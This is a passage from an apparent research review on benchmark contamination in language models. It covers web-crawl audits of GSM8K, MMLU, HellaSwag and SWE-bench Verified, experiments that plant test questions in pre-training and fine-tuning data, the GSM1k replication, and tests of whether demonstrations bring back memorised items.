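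*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes a database in which the organisers of CONDA, a workshop on contamination, tried to gather all such findings. It has 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 datasets and 42 training corpora or models. (The paper's counts of 432 positive and 144 negative findings add up to 576, not 566.) Some contributors had searched training text and others had only questioned a model, and the organisers warn that the results are "hardly comparable". Any rate above 0% counts as contamination, so a benchmark with one leaked question gets the same label as one that leaked in full. The database is useful for finding out who has checked a benchmark, but the number of entries doesn't measure how contaminated benchmarks are.

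### Why the rate changes from month to month

GSM8K's contamination rate in the six successive crawls of 2025 was 5.0%, 0.8%, 6.9%, 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3%. Each crawl visits only part of the web, so a single page that lists most of a benchmark can raise its rate from almost zero to 74%. The rise in May and fall in June are therefore probably due to which pages were crawled, rather than to test questions being posted and then removed.

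The figures for MGSM, a benchmark made from 250 of GSM8K's test problems, fit this explanation. In the March crawl, the search flagged 35.6% of MGSM, or 89 problems, and 6.9% of GSM8K, which would be about 91 of the full test's 1,319 problems. These are probably the same 90 or so problems, which could have happened if the crawler found one page with part of the test on it.

Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches in the January crawl to a Hugging Face dataset that pairs GSM8K problems with deliberately wrong solutions, to test whether a model can spot errors. A model that memorised that page would have learned wrong answers to the questions.

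A developer who trains on years of crawls gets every page that any of them captured, unless filtering removes it. This is probably why MMLU's rate is twice as high in DCLM-baseline as in the single crawl of January 2025. For a model trained on all six crawls, GSM8K's 74% is therefore more relevant than the typical month's figure.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points and the 40% in the table is 12 problems. The zeros for the Pile and DCLM-baseline are uninformative because both collections ended before the contest took place.

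The Pile contains 13% of MMLU's questions, even though it ends in 2020, the year MMLU came out. Many MMLU questions were taken from practice exams that were on the web before the benchmark existed, and these questions probably account for most of the matches.

Li and colleagues compared pages from 2017–2020 with pages from 2020–2023 to measure growth over a longer period. MMLU's rate rose from 8.7% to 29.1%, and benchmarks built from exams rose by up to 21 percentage points. The rates for CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande rose by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. People wrote WinoGrande's questions from scratch, so the questions weren't online before the benchmark existed. The growth may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers found the pages with a search engine in 2023, which couldn't return old pages that had since disappeared.

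### Did the answer leak with the question?

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify what had leaked for each contaminated question, based on about 850 characters of text around the question's rarest matching string.

| What the surrounding text contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
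| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question only | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| An unrelated match | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

One unrelated match was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which appeared in dialogue. The shares of questions found with their answers may be too low, because an answer key further down the page or on another page counts as missing.

The share was even higher in the audit by Li and colleagues, where the answer was present for 83% of the flagged MMLU questions, 84% for ARC-Challenge and 96% for HellaSwag. But their method favours a high share. They searched Bing for each question joined to its correct answer, then checked whether the addresses of the matching pages were in Common Crawl's index. Pages with only the question match such a query less well, so the search was less likely to find them.

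They also compared models' scores on flagged and unflagged questions. The biggest difference was on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions with a contamination rate of 45.8%. The Chinese model Yi 6B, given five demonstrations, got 67% of the clean questions right, 80% of the flagged ones, and 81% of those flagged together with their answers. If leakage caused the whole 12.9-point difference between clean and flagged questions, it raised Yi's overall few-shot score by about 6 points (45.8% of 12.9). Two models trained mainly on English, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, did not do clearly better on the flagged questions, which is some evidence that those questions weren't simply easier. The evidence would be stronger if these models had been good at the test, but Llama 2 7B got only 31% of the clean questions right, and guessing among four options would get 25%.

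On MMLU, most models did about as well on flagged questions as on clean ones, despite the 29% contamination rate. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B did 6 points better on flagged passages, but this gap is uncertain because the standard error is about 3.5 points. The flagged group apparently had only 115 passages, since the scores of all seven Llama base models on it are multiples of 1/115.

Li and colleagues used demonstrations for C-Eval and MMLU but not for the other benchmarks. They didn't test any benchmark both with and without demonstrations, so their results bear on whether contamination inflates scores, but not on whether it inflates the gain from demonstrations.

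### Why HellaSwag is at 0% in one audit and 12% in another

Many of HellaSwag's passages come from WikiHow articles, and the correct choice among the four endings is the text that came next in the article.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of threshold. Xu and colleagues checked 1,000 HellaSwag passages against DCLM-baseline and found none that were dirty, but 341 that were suspicious. With a threshold of 20% of strings instead of 80%, they would have reported HellaSwag contamination rates of 34.1% for DCLM-baseline, 2.7% for the Pile and 3.6% for the January 2025 crawl.

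A 20% threshold also has flaws. It flags 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in DCLM-baseline, whose text ends in 2022. These must be false alarms because the text predates the contest. They may be due to stock phrases that appear in the contest every year.

Reported rates also depend on the matching rule. Xu and colleagues required identical characters, including capitals. HellaSwag's versions of WikiHow passages contain added markers for headings and steps, so any 50-character string that crosses a marker won't match the original article. This may be why so many passages ended up in the middle category. Li and colleagues used METEOR, a similarity score that allows for inserted phrases and different word forms, and flagged anything above 0.75.

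The two audits also differed in the text they searched for and the questions they used. Xu and colleagues sampled the test split, whose answers are not public, and searched for the opening alone. Li and colleagues searched for the opening with its correct ending, and they used the validation split, which most outside testers use because its answers are available.

Meta's contamination rate of 8.4% for HellaSwag comes from Llama 2's actual training text. Li and colleagues got 8.3% from web pages of the same period and took the agreement as support for their method. But they also report 8.3 points as the *rise* in HellaSwag's rate between that period and a later one. If the later rate was 12.4%, the two claims conflict, because a rise of 8.3 points would put the earlier rate at about 4%, half of Meta's figure.

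A bigger limitation of all these web searches is that they don't show what any particular model was trained on. Finding a question in Common Crawl shows that a developer could have trained on it, but developers discard most of what they crawl, and some delete known test questions. OpenAI tried to do so before training GPT-3, which may be part of the reason for the 1.5% in the table. Developers also train on books, code and user data that no web crawl contains. People often overlook this distinction when they quote the rates. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites Li and colleagues as having found contamination of up to 45% "across popular LLMs". That figure is the share of C-Eval's questions that appeared on web pages up to 2023, and Li and colleagues did not examine any model's training data.

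Which HellaSwag figure to use depends on the kind of contamination a reader wants to measure. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls contamination direct if keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented it, and derivative if the model instead learned from the material that the benchmark's creators used. HellaSwag's creators used WikiHow, which would have been on the web even if the benchmark had been kept secret. The rate near zero is a reasonable answer to whether copies of HellaSwag itself are common in web text, though an exact search would miss altered copies. The 12% is more relevant to whether a model may have read the correct endings.

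### SWE-bench Verified, a near-zero rate that misled

SWE-bench Verified has one of the lowest rates in the table. Each task gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before the fix. The model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In the January 2025 crawl, Xu and colleagues found one dirty task out of 500, or 0.2%. The page they found had the bug report but not the fix.

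OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in at least 59% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Some tests reject correct solutions, for example because they require a function name that the bug report never mentions.

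To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the official fix, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much. Each model questioned reproduced the official fix or the task's exact wording in at least some cases. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, named the file and function involved in one fix and quoted word for word the programmer's comment above the relevant lines.

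Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. When a test requires something that the bug report doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the real fix has an advantage over one that works from the report. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the Django web framework added this parameter around version 4.1.

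These 31 tasks are worth 6 points on a 500-task benchmark. Memory may not explain all of them, since a model can sometimes guess what a test requires. The evidence that these models had seen some of the fixes is strong, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could reproduce or estimate how far contamination inflated the overall scores.

Xu and colleagues' search was unlikely to find this because it looked for the text of the bug reports, while the answers are in the projects' own code, which many model developers train on directly. By Angulo and colleagues' test, much of this contamination is derivative, because keeping the benchmark secret would not have kept Django's code out of the training data. SWE-bench Verified is supposed to measure whether a model can work out a fix, and a model that remembers the fix doesn't need to, even if knowing Django's code is, as some would say,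 a legitimate skill for a programming model.

The same caution applies to the other programming benchmarks in the audit. HumanEval's rate never exceeds 0.6%, but under Singh and colleagues' more sensitive rule, overlap appeared to have raised one Llama model's score on it by 18 points. LiveCodeBench has no dirty problems in any of the eight bodies of text, but 188 of its 880 problems were suspicious in the January 2025 crawl. Some of those are probably false alarms, like those for AIME.

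OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's contamination tests had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of these faulty tasks rather than contamination.

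### What developers disclose now

Developers have never published many of these rates. Li and colleagues complained in 2023 that Meta had given contamination results for only two of the more than 20 benchmarks it used to test Llama 2. OpenAI disclosed more for GPT-4, giving a rate for each of 34 exams. The rate was above 20% for nine of them and zero for four.

There is little sign of improvement. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders review 38 documents, including the system cards that developers publish with new models, papers introducing benchmarks, and third-party evaluation reports. Only two (5%) fully stated what had been done about direct contamination, and only 21% mentioned it at all. Three fully addressed whether the model's training data was more recent than the events in the test. System cards disclosed the least of the three types.

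These percentages are probably too low as a measure of whole documents. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each one, so a system card that discussed contamination only for a later benchmark was not counted as discussing it. The coders also gave the same code for direct contamination in only 69% of the 29 documents in the main comparison, and a third person settled the disputes. Some developers describe their checks, as the reports on K2-Horizon and Nemotron 3.5 show, but describing a check is not the same as reporting a contamination rate for each benchmark.

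Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score come with a short form that records what the tester did about each type of contamination, with "unknown" as an acceptable entry. Outsiders who test a closed model would have to write "unknown" for direct contamination.

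## Planting test questions in training data, and writing new ones

To measure the effect of leaked test questions, researchers train two models in the same way, except that one model's training data includes the questions, and then give both models the test. The questions are equally hard for both, so the difference in scores comes from the leak. Searching the training text can't isolate this effect, because a model may do better on leaked questions because they are easier.

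*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses 2,048 small database and Python tasks, each with a unique key and four plausible values. Only a private list links the key to the right value, so even a very capable model that hasn't been trained on the answers can only guess, which gives 25% accuracy. Singh trained pairs of adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model), with each adapter in a pair trained on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Every task could therefore be tested on one adapter that had been trained on its answer and one that hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and two kinds of task, and all four effects were significant.

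These effects are small, given that each adapter saw each answer 64 times (32 repeats in each of two formats) and perfect recall would have added 75 points. One likely reason is that Singh ran the adapters with scaling factors of 0.28 to 0.44, which presumably weakened them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that exposure can raise a score, but the size of its effects is a poor estimate of how much a real leak adds.

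### Planting questions during pre-training

The early experiments of this kind used small models. Magar and Schwartz planted labelled examples in the pre-training text of models with 110 and 345 million parameters (*Data Contamination*, 2022). Jiang and colleagues used models with 124 to 774 million parameters and found that adding more copies of the planted text sometimes raised the score at first and then lowered it (*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, 2024).

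Later studies used larger models or varied more conditions. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2026) planted whole copies of the MATH test split (5,000 competition problems with worked solutions) and trained a separate model for each number of copies. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (Kocyigit, Briakou et al., 2025) planted translation tests. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas et al., 2024) planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, repeating some more often than others within the same model's training data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) assigned the number of copies at random and also trained a matching version of each main model without the planted text. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) gave existing models extra pre-training and then fine-tuned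 them.

| Study | Parameters | Copies of each question | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | 1 to 3,162 | Mixed into the pre-training text | Almost none up to 10 copies, near the maximum score from about 100 |
| Kocyigit and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | 1, 10 or 100 | At 30%, 60% or 90% of training, or spread out | Up to about 9 BLEU points (1 billion) and 30 (8 billion) |
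| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million to 1.6 billion | 4 to 144 | Spread out, or in one early block | 5 to 20 points from 4 copies in 7 billion tokens |
| Wei and colleagues | 1 and 8 billion | 1 to 256 | Spread out, or in one half or quarter of training | Higher scores on three tests from a single copy |
| Kocyigit and Yildirim | 0.5 to 4 billion | 5 | First 2 billion of 25 billion extra tokens | Near zero, then mostly 2 to 4 points after fine-tuning |

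### Number of copies and size of model

More copies usually mean a higher score. The largest model that Bordt and colleagues trained from scratch got 52% of the unplanted questions right. It got 68% of those planted 4 times, 82% of those planted 12 times and 95% of those planted 144 times.

On MATH, by contrast, 10 copies barely changed the scores. The type of test probably explains much of the difference. In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, but to reproduce a memorised solution, it has to get one token after another right. If it gets each token right 99% of the time, the probability that it completes a 100-token solution is 0.99^100, or about 37%, but for a 400-token solution it is 0.99^400, or about 2%.

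The result also depends on the temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so it can reproduce a long memorised solution as long as each memorised token remains the most likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, scores roughly halved for lightly contaminated models and fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. A drop this large might be a useful sign of contamination in other models. But these small models had almost no mathematical ability, so a larger model with some ability would probably lose less.

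The number of copies should also be compared with the amount of other training text. The MATH test split has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens used to train the 344-million-parameter model. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3's, 100 copies would make up only 0.001%.

Exposure to the test problems lowered the models' loss on them (how badly they predicted each token) well before it changed their scores. With a single copy in the training data, almost all the models had a loss below 3.59. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that a model without the leak could not get below this level even with unlimited training computation. That estimate extrapolates from five small models, so it is shaky. The result is more useful as evidence that, as in Sela's experiments, a model's probabilities can reveal a leak that adds nothing to its score.

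Larger models gain more from the same leak. In the translation experiments, full leaks raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores 2.5 times as much, on average, as the 1-billion-parameter model's. Bordt and colleagues found that, with 7 billion tokens of training text, four copies of the test questions raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20.

But larger models usually train on more text, which weakens the effect of leaked test questions. Bordt and colleagues compared the amount of training text with the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. For a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the recommended amount of text and nothing detectable at 15 times that amount. When they increased model size and text together according to the rule, the effect of four copies rose from 6 points to about 16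 and then levelled off. Many recent models train on at least ten times the recommended amount, so a few copies may affect them less than these figures suggest. Wei and colleagues found a similar weakening on nearly all of their tests when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

### Leaks without answers, and rewording

Kocyigit and colleagues planted complete translation pairs, only the original texts, or only the translations. Complete pairs consistently raised scores, while either side alone had smaller and less consistent effects. The gain was largest when the planted text had exactly the same layout as the test prompt, and smaller when the two halves of a pair appeared as separate documents.

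Training on these test pairs might also have made the models better translators in general. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the following year's test, which they had not planted. On average, complete pairs raised scores on the planted test by up to 26 BLEU points more than on the new one, so most of the improvement was specific to the leaked material. The models also needed some knowledge of a language to benefit from a leak. For Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, which the researchers had deliberately excluded from the training text, the larger model's BLEU score stayed below 2 even with 100 copies.

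Rewording test questions often removes the benefit of having trained on them. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, contaminated models did no better than clean ones. Wei and colleagues planted multiple-choice versions of some questions from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and then tested models on the same questions as sentences to complete. Accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose. These results fit the finding that older models no longer showed a clear drop after their training cutoffs on the rewritten LiveCodeBench problems.

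In *LeakScale*, however, paraphrasing the tasks hardly reduced the effect, and changing the structure of the database or program still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The difference may arise because Singh planted a link between a key and a value, which a reworded task still contains, whereas a MATH solution is a long passage that the model has to continue from a familiar beginning. Rewording therefore works better against recitation than against recall of a short fact.

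### When the leak occurs, and whether models forget it

Planted questions have their strongest effect right after the model sees them. In one German-to-English translation test with 100 planted copies, a gain of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 over roughly 100,000 more training steps. Wei and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model retained none of the planted material if that material appeared only in the first quarter of training.

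Researchers disagree about when planted copies have the most effect. Kocyigit and colleagues found the largest lasting effects when the copies were spread out over training, as did Bordt and colleagues. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised more when all the copies came in the last quarter. Both findings could be right, because Kocyigit and colleagues planted their late copies at 90% of training, when each step changes the weights very little. Wei and colleagues' late copies started earlier, and no clean training followed them.

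Bordt and colleagues studied forgetting by planting test questions in one early block of the training data. After a 124-million-parameter model had trained on another 12.5 billion tokens, it did no better on the planted questions, even those it had seen 144 times, than on questions that hadn't been planted. When the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the forgetting stopped before it was complete.

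They repeated the test with OLMo-7B, a much larger model, by planting four benchmarks four times each in the middle of its training. This raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and no significant gain remained on the other two benchmarks.

Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, is one cause. If the settings stay constant, the share of an update that remains n steps later is

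w = (1 − γλ)^n

where γ is the learning rate (the size of each step) and λ is the strength of the decay. For example, if γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot planted questions faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore used it to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. But an early update also influences the updates that follow, so some of its effect can survive even after its direct contribution has decayed.

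A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that 144 copies still had a significant effect after the same relative amount of further training. The smallest number of copies also had a significant effect, but the numbers in between did not. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed in difficulty, which is a risk whenever a study compares different questions within one model.

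### Forgotten leaks can resurface

In these experiments, "forgotten" means that the contaminated model no longer scores higher than it would have without the leak. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested whether the information was actually gone. They added five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions at the start of extra pre-training for two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 3 models. The contaminated models' advantage over clean versions rose and then almost disappeared. They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' practice questions, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Although this data contained no test questions, the contaminated models scored higher again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4.

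The size of this effect is uncertain. With GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, the difference between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.8 points if we treat the scores as independent. A gap of 2 points could easily be chance, though similar gaps across several models and both benchmarks are more convincing. The training data of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 is also not public, so even the "clean" versions may already have been trained on these questions, which would make the measured gap too small.

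After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models were ahead only on the leaked benchmarks, but after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, they were also somewhat ahead on HumanEval and on GSM-Plus, an altered version of GSM8K. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as real learning from the leaked material. The HumanEval result is better evidence for that than the GSM-Plus result, because GSM-Plus is similar enough to GSM8K that recall could help.

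Fine-tuning doesn't always restore the advantage a model gets from leaked test questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's practice problems, predictions of the test solutions improved for models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but worsened for models trained on more. The heavily contaminated models learned something about new problems but lost some of the text they had memorised. A clean result for a released model's base version therefore doesn't establish whether the fine-tuned version benefits from a leak.

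Leaks during fine-tuning can have much larger effects. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) mixed test questions into Mistral 7B's fine-tuning data, three times each. The following table gives the model's accuracy. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions.

| What leaked into fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, clean model | TruthfulQA, contaminated | MMLU, clean model | MMLU, contaminated |
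|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test questions themselves | 29% | 98% | 45% | 89% |
| Paraphrases of the test questions | 25% | 97% | 43% | 88% |
| Other questions from the same benchmark | 27% | 86% | 41% | 48% |

Paraphrases helped almost as much as exact copies, whereas Wei and colleagues found that planting paraphrased MMLU questions in pre-training data did not help a model answer the originals. The model also improved by 59 points on TruthfulQA questions that had not leaked in any form (bottom row). It had presumably learned what kind of answer counts as correct, which is easier for a test built around one idea than for MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects.

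### Practice on the task

Recall can't explain better scores on questions that never leaked, so the TruthfulQA result is an example of task contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues studied this effect using training examples that match test questions in meaning, most of which word-matching filters miss. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data, and found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the Codeforces problems and for every MBPP problem.

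The researchers call these figures lower bounds because they checked only the closest matches. But errors by the language model that judged the matches could make the figures too high. In a check against human labels, the model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, with 100 candidates for each problem in each dataset, a problem with no real duplicates could have five or six false ones per dataset. A second, stronger model reviewed the accepted pairs, but 76% is a true lower bound only if that review removed nearly all of these errors.

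They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The benchmarks were MuSR (long reasoning puzzles told as stories), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MBPP. For MuSR, the table uses the duplicates that differed most from the originals, and for ZebraLogic it uses simple paraphrases.

| Benchmark and training data | Accuracy before | After, half with duplicates | After, other half |
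|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, duplicates in meaning | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, duplicates in meaning | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, duplicates in meaning | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions whose duplicates it had never seen. Removing leaked questions and rescoring can therefore badly underestimate the gain from contamination. If the training data contained exact copies of half the questions, this method would give an estimated gain of 0.5 × (87.9 − 87.3) = 0.3 points, even though training had raised the whole score by almost 22 points.

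It is debatable whether those 22 points are inflation. The training answers included step-by-step reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, so Olmo 3 may have learned a better way to approach this kind of puzzle. A better teacher model produced larger gains, which supports that explanation. Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement "shallow" because scores on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, did not rise. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on those, close to guessing, so the test might not have detected a moderate improvement. Training on questions that duplicated MBPP's in meaning raised the score on HumanEval, the comparison test, from 55% to 67%. That looks more like better programming than narrow practice. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's earlier training included about half of the test.

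A final experiment used four duplicates of each question per 10,000 training examples, a rate of contamination the researchers consider realistic. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR questions than versions trained on clean data. However, the rate came from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises with many natural duplicates, while the researchers found none for MuSR in the data they searched. Olmo 3's advantage also arose partly because the clean version's accuracy fell from 57% to 51% between the fifth and tenth passes.

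The evidence is more consistent with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison of base models, in which training all the models equally on the test tasks almost eliminated newer models' lead. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but because it adds task-specific training, it can't be used to measure how well any of them would learn an unfamiliar task from demonstrations.

### GSM1k, a new copy of GSM8K

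Outsiders usually can't retrain a model without the test questions, but they can write new questions as similar to them as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. They had people write new problems without help from language models, discarded any for which a second person got a different answer, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

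The comparison is only as good as the match in difficulty, which they tested in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one. People picked out the new problem 21.8% of the time, which is not significantly better than the 20% expected from guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. On average, people solved 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.
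- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference. This is weaker evidence, because models that can solve very few problems of either kind can't show much of a difference.

Each model received five demonstrations from GSM8K's practice questions for both the old and new problems. The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems.

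| Model family or model (2024 or earlier) | Result on GSM1k compared with GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Phi, most Mistral models | Lower for almost every version and size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma, CodeLlama | Same pattern, but weaker |
| GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral Large | Little or no drop |

For a model that gets about 80% right, chance can produce a difference of about 3 points between the two sets. A 2-point drop in a single model could therefore be noise, but an 8-point drop is clear evidence of a problem. Small drops are less likely to be noise if they appear consistently across a model family.

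Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of GSM8K's test questions, which suggests that memorisation was partly responsible. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so something else, perhaps practice with GSM8K's style, probably contributed too. The affected models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

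Mistral Large's score did not drop, although those of smaller models from the same company did. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination, and think it more likely that a strong model can solve the problems anyway. A leak also adds less to a strong model's score. If a model would get 95% right without a leak, recalling the answers to a random 40% of the questions adds only 2 points (40% of the remaining 5). The same leak adds 20 points for a model that would get 50%. A small drop in a leading model therefore shows that its score is about right, but its training data may still have included test questions.

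### Editing existing tasks

A newer approach changes existing tasks instead of writing new ones. MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026) alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the programming benchmark DeepSWE. In a rerun for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi-K3.1-Pro dropped 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

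These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but they are harder to interpret. Human solving times showed that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K. The rerun has no similar check, and an extra or unusual requirement could make a programming task harder for anyone. The similar drops for two different models would fit either contamination or harder tasks. A model that had certainly not seen DeepSWE would be a useful control.

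Separate evidence suggests that Kimi-K3.1-Pro was exposed to another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. In 9 of 63 tasks, its output while solving the task included rules from the hidden tests that were missing from its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. When the researchers prompted it to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody, its output included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This makes recall on DeepSWE more plausible, but doesn't show how much of the 15.8 points recall explains.

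### What the experiments leave open about demonstrations

Few of these studies can show whether contamination changes the in-context gain. Bordt and colleagues tested their models zero-shot, as Wei and colleagues did for most of their benchmarks, so their results concern inflation of the zero-shot score (d0). The GSM1k comparison used five demonstrations throughout, so it estimates inflation of the few-shot score (dk). Zhang and colleagues also varied the number and source of the demonstrations and found the same general pattern, which suggests that the inflation didn't depend heavily on a particular prompt. However, they did not calculate how the inflation affected the gain.

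Heavy contamination can leave little room for demonstrations to improve accuracy. The model that got 95.4% of its most frequently planted questions right zero-shot could gain at most 4.6 points from demonstrations. On questions planted four times, it got 68% right, so the gain could have been large or small.

With the *Hubble* models, a tester could measure dk − d0 directly, because Wei and colleagues published each contaminated model along with a matching clean one. The tester could run both models in each pair on the planted questions, with and without demonstrations. The clean model's gain from demonstrations would be Tk − T0, and subtracting it from the contaminated model's gain would give dk − d0.

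## Testing whether demonstrations bring back memorised data

Contamination could inflate the in-context gain if demonstrations help a model recall training text, or shrink it if they interfere with recall. Results from Golchin and colleagues point to the first possibility, and those from Zawalski and colleagues point to the second.

### Asking GPT-4 to finish dataset items

The recall test in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* has four steps:

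1. Take an item from a dataset and cut it in two after 60% to 80% of its words.
2. Give the model the first part and the item's label, and have it write the second part.
3. Put 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations in front. Each is another item from the dataset, cut in two, with both parts and its label shown.
4. Compare the model's ending with the real one, and count exact and near-exact matches as memorised.

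Golchin and colleagues ran this test on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, with 200 items from the training split of each of four datasets. The task in WNLI, as in RTE, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In TREC, the task is to sort questions by the kind of answer they need, such as a place or a number, and in DBpedia it is to sort Wikipedia abstracts into 14 categories. GPT-4 also judged the matches, and human reviewers changed 5% of its judgements.

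Without demonstrations, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. It reproduced 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 demonstrations and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. On TREC and DBpedia, almost all of the rise came with the first 25 demonstrations, while on WNLI and RTE, recall kept rising as more were added.

Leaving out the labels made little difference on three of the datasets. On WNLI it lowered recall by 22.5 points with 200 demonstrations, because some items share a first sentence and only the label shows which second sentence the tester wants. For example, "Bill passed the gameboy to John because his turn was next" is followed by "John's turn was next" in one item and "Bill's turn was next" in another.

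### Recall or a good guess?

One WNLI item in the paper begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and its label indicates that the second sentence follows from the first. GPT-4 correctly gave the second sentence as "Pete is very successful." But someone who had never seen WNLI could do the same after reading a few demonstrations, because the second sentence repeats part of the first with a name in place of the pronoun, and the label helps to show which name. Recall rose more on WNLI than on any other dataset in the paper.

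A control would show how much of the rise is guesswork. The tester could write new items in the style of each dataset and run the same test on them, since GPT-4 can't have seen these items. If matches on the new items also rose from 15% to 40%, GPT-4 would be guessing from a pattern in the demonstrations. Golchin and colleagues had no such control, because they deliberately chose datasets that earlier tests suggested were in GPT-4's training data.

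The matching rule could also count a guess as a match. One of the examples used to show the judge what a near-exact match looks like consists of a headline about the anniversary of the Normandy landings and a longer rewording of it. As the number of demonstrations grew, many near-exact matches became exact. Golchin and colleagues see this as memorisation becoming more explicit, but a model can also learn a dataset's conventions from demonstrations, such as TREC's space before each question mark, and this could make a near-exact match exact.

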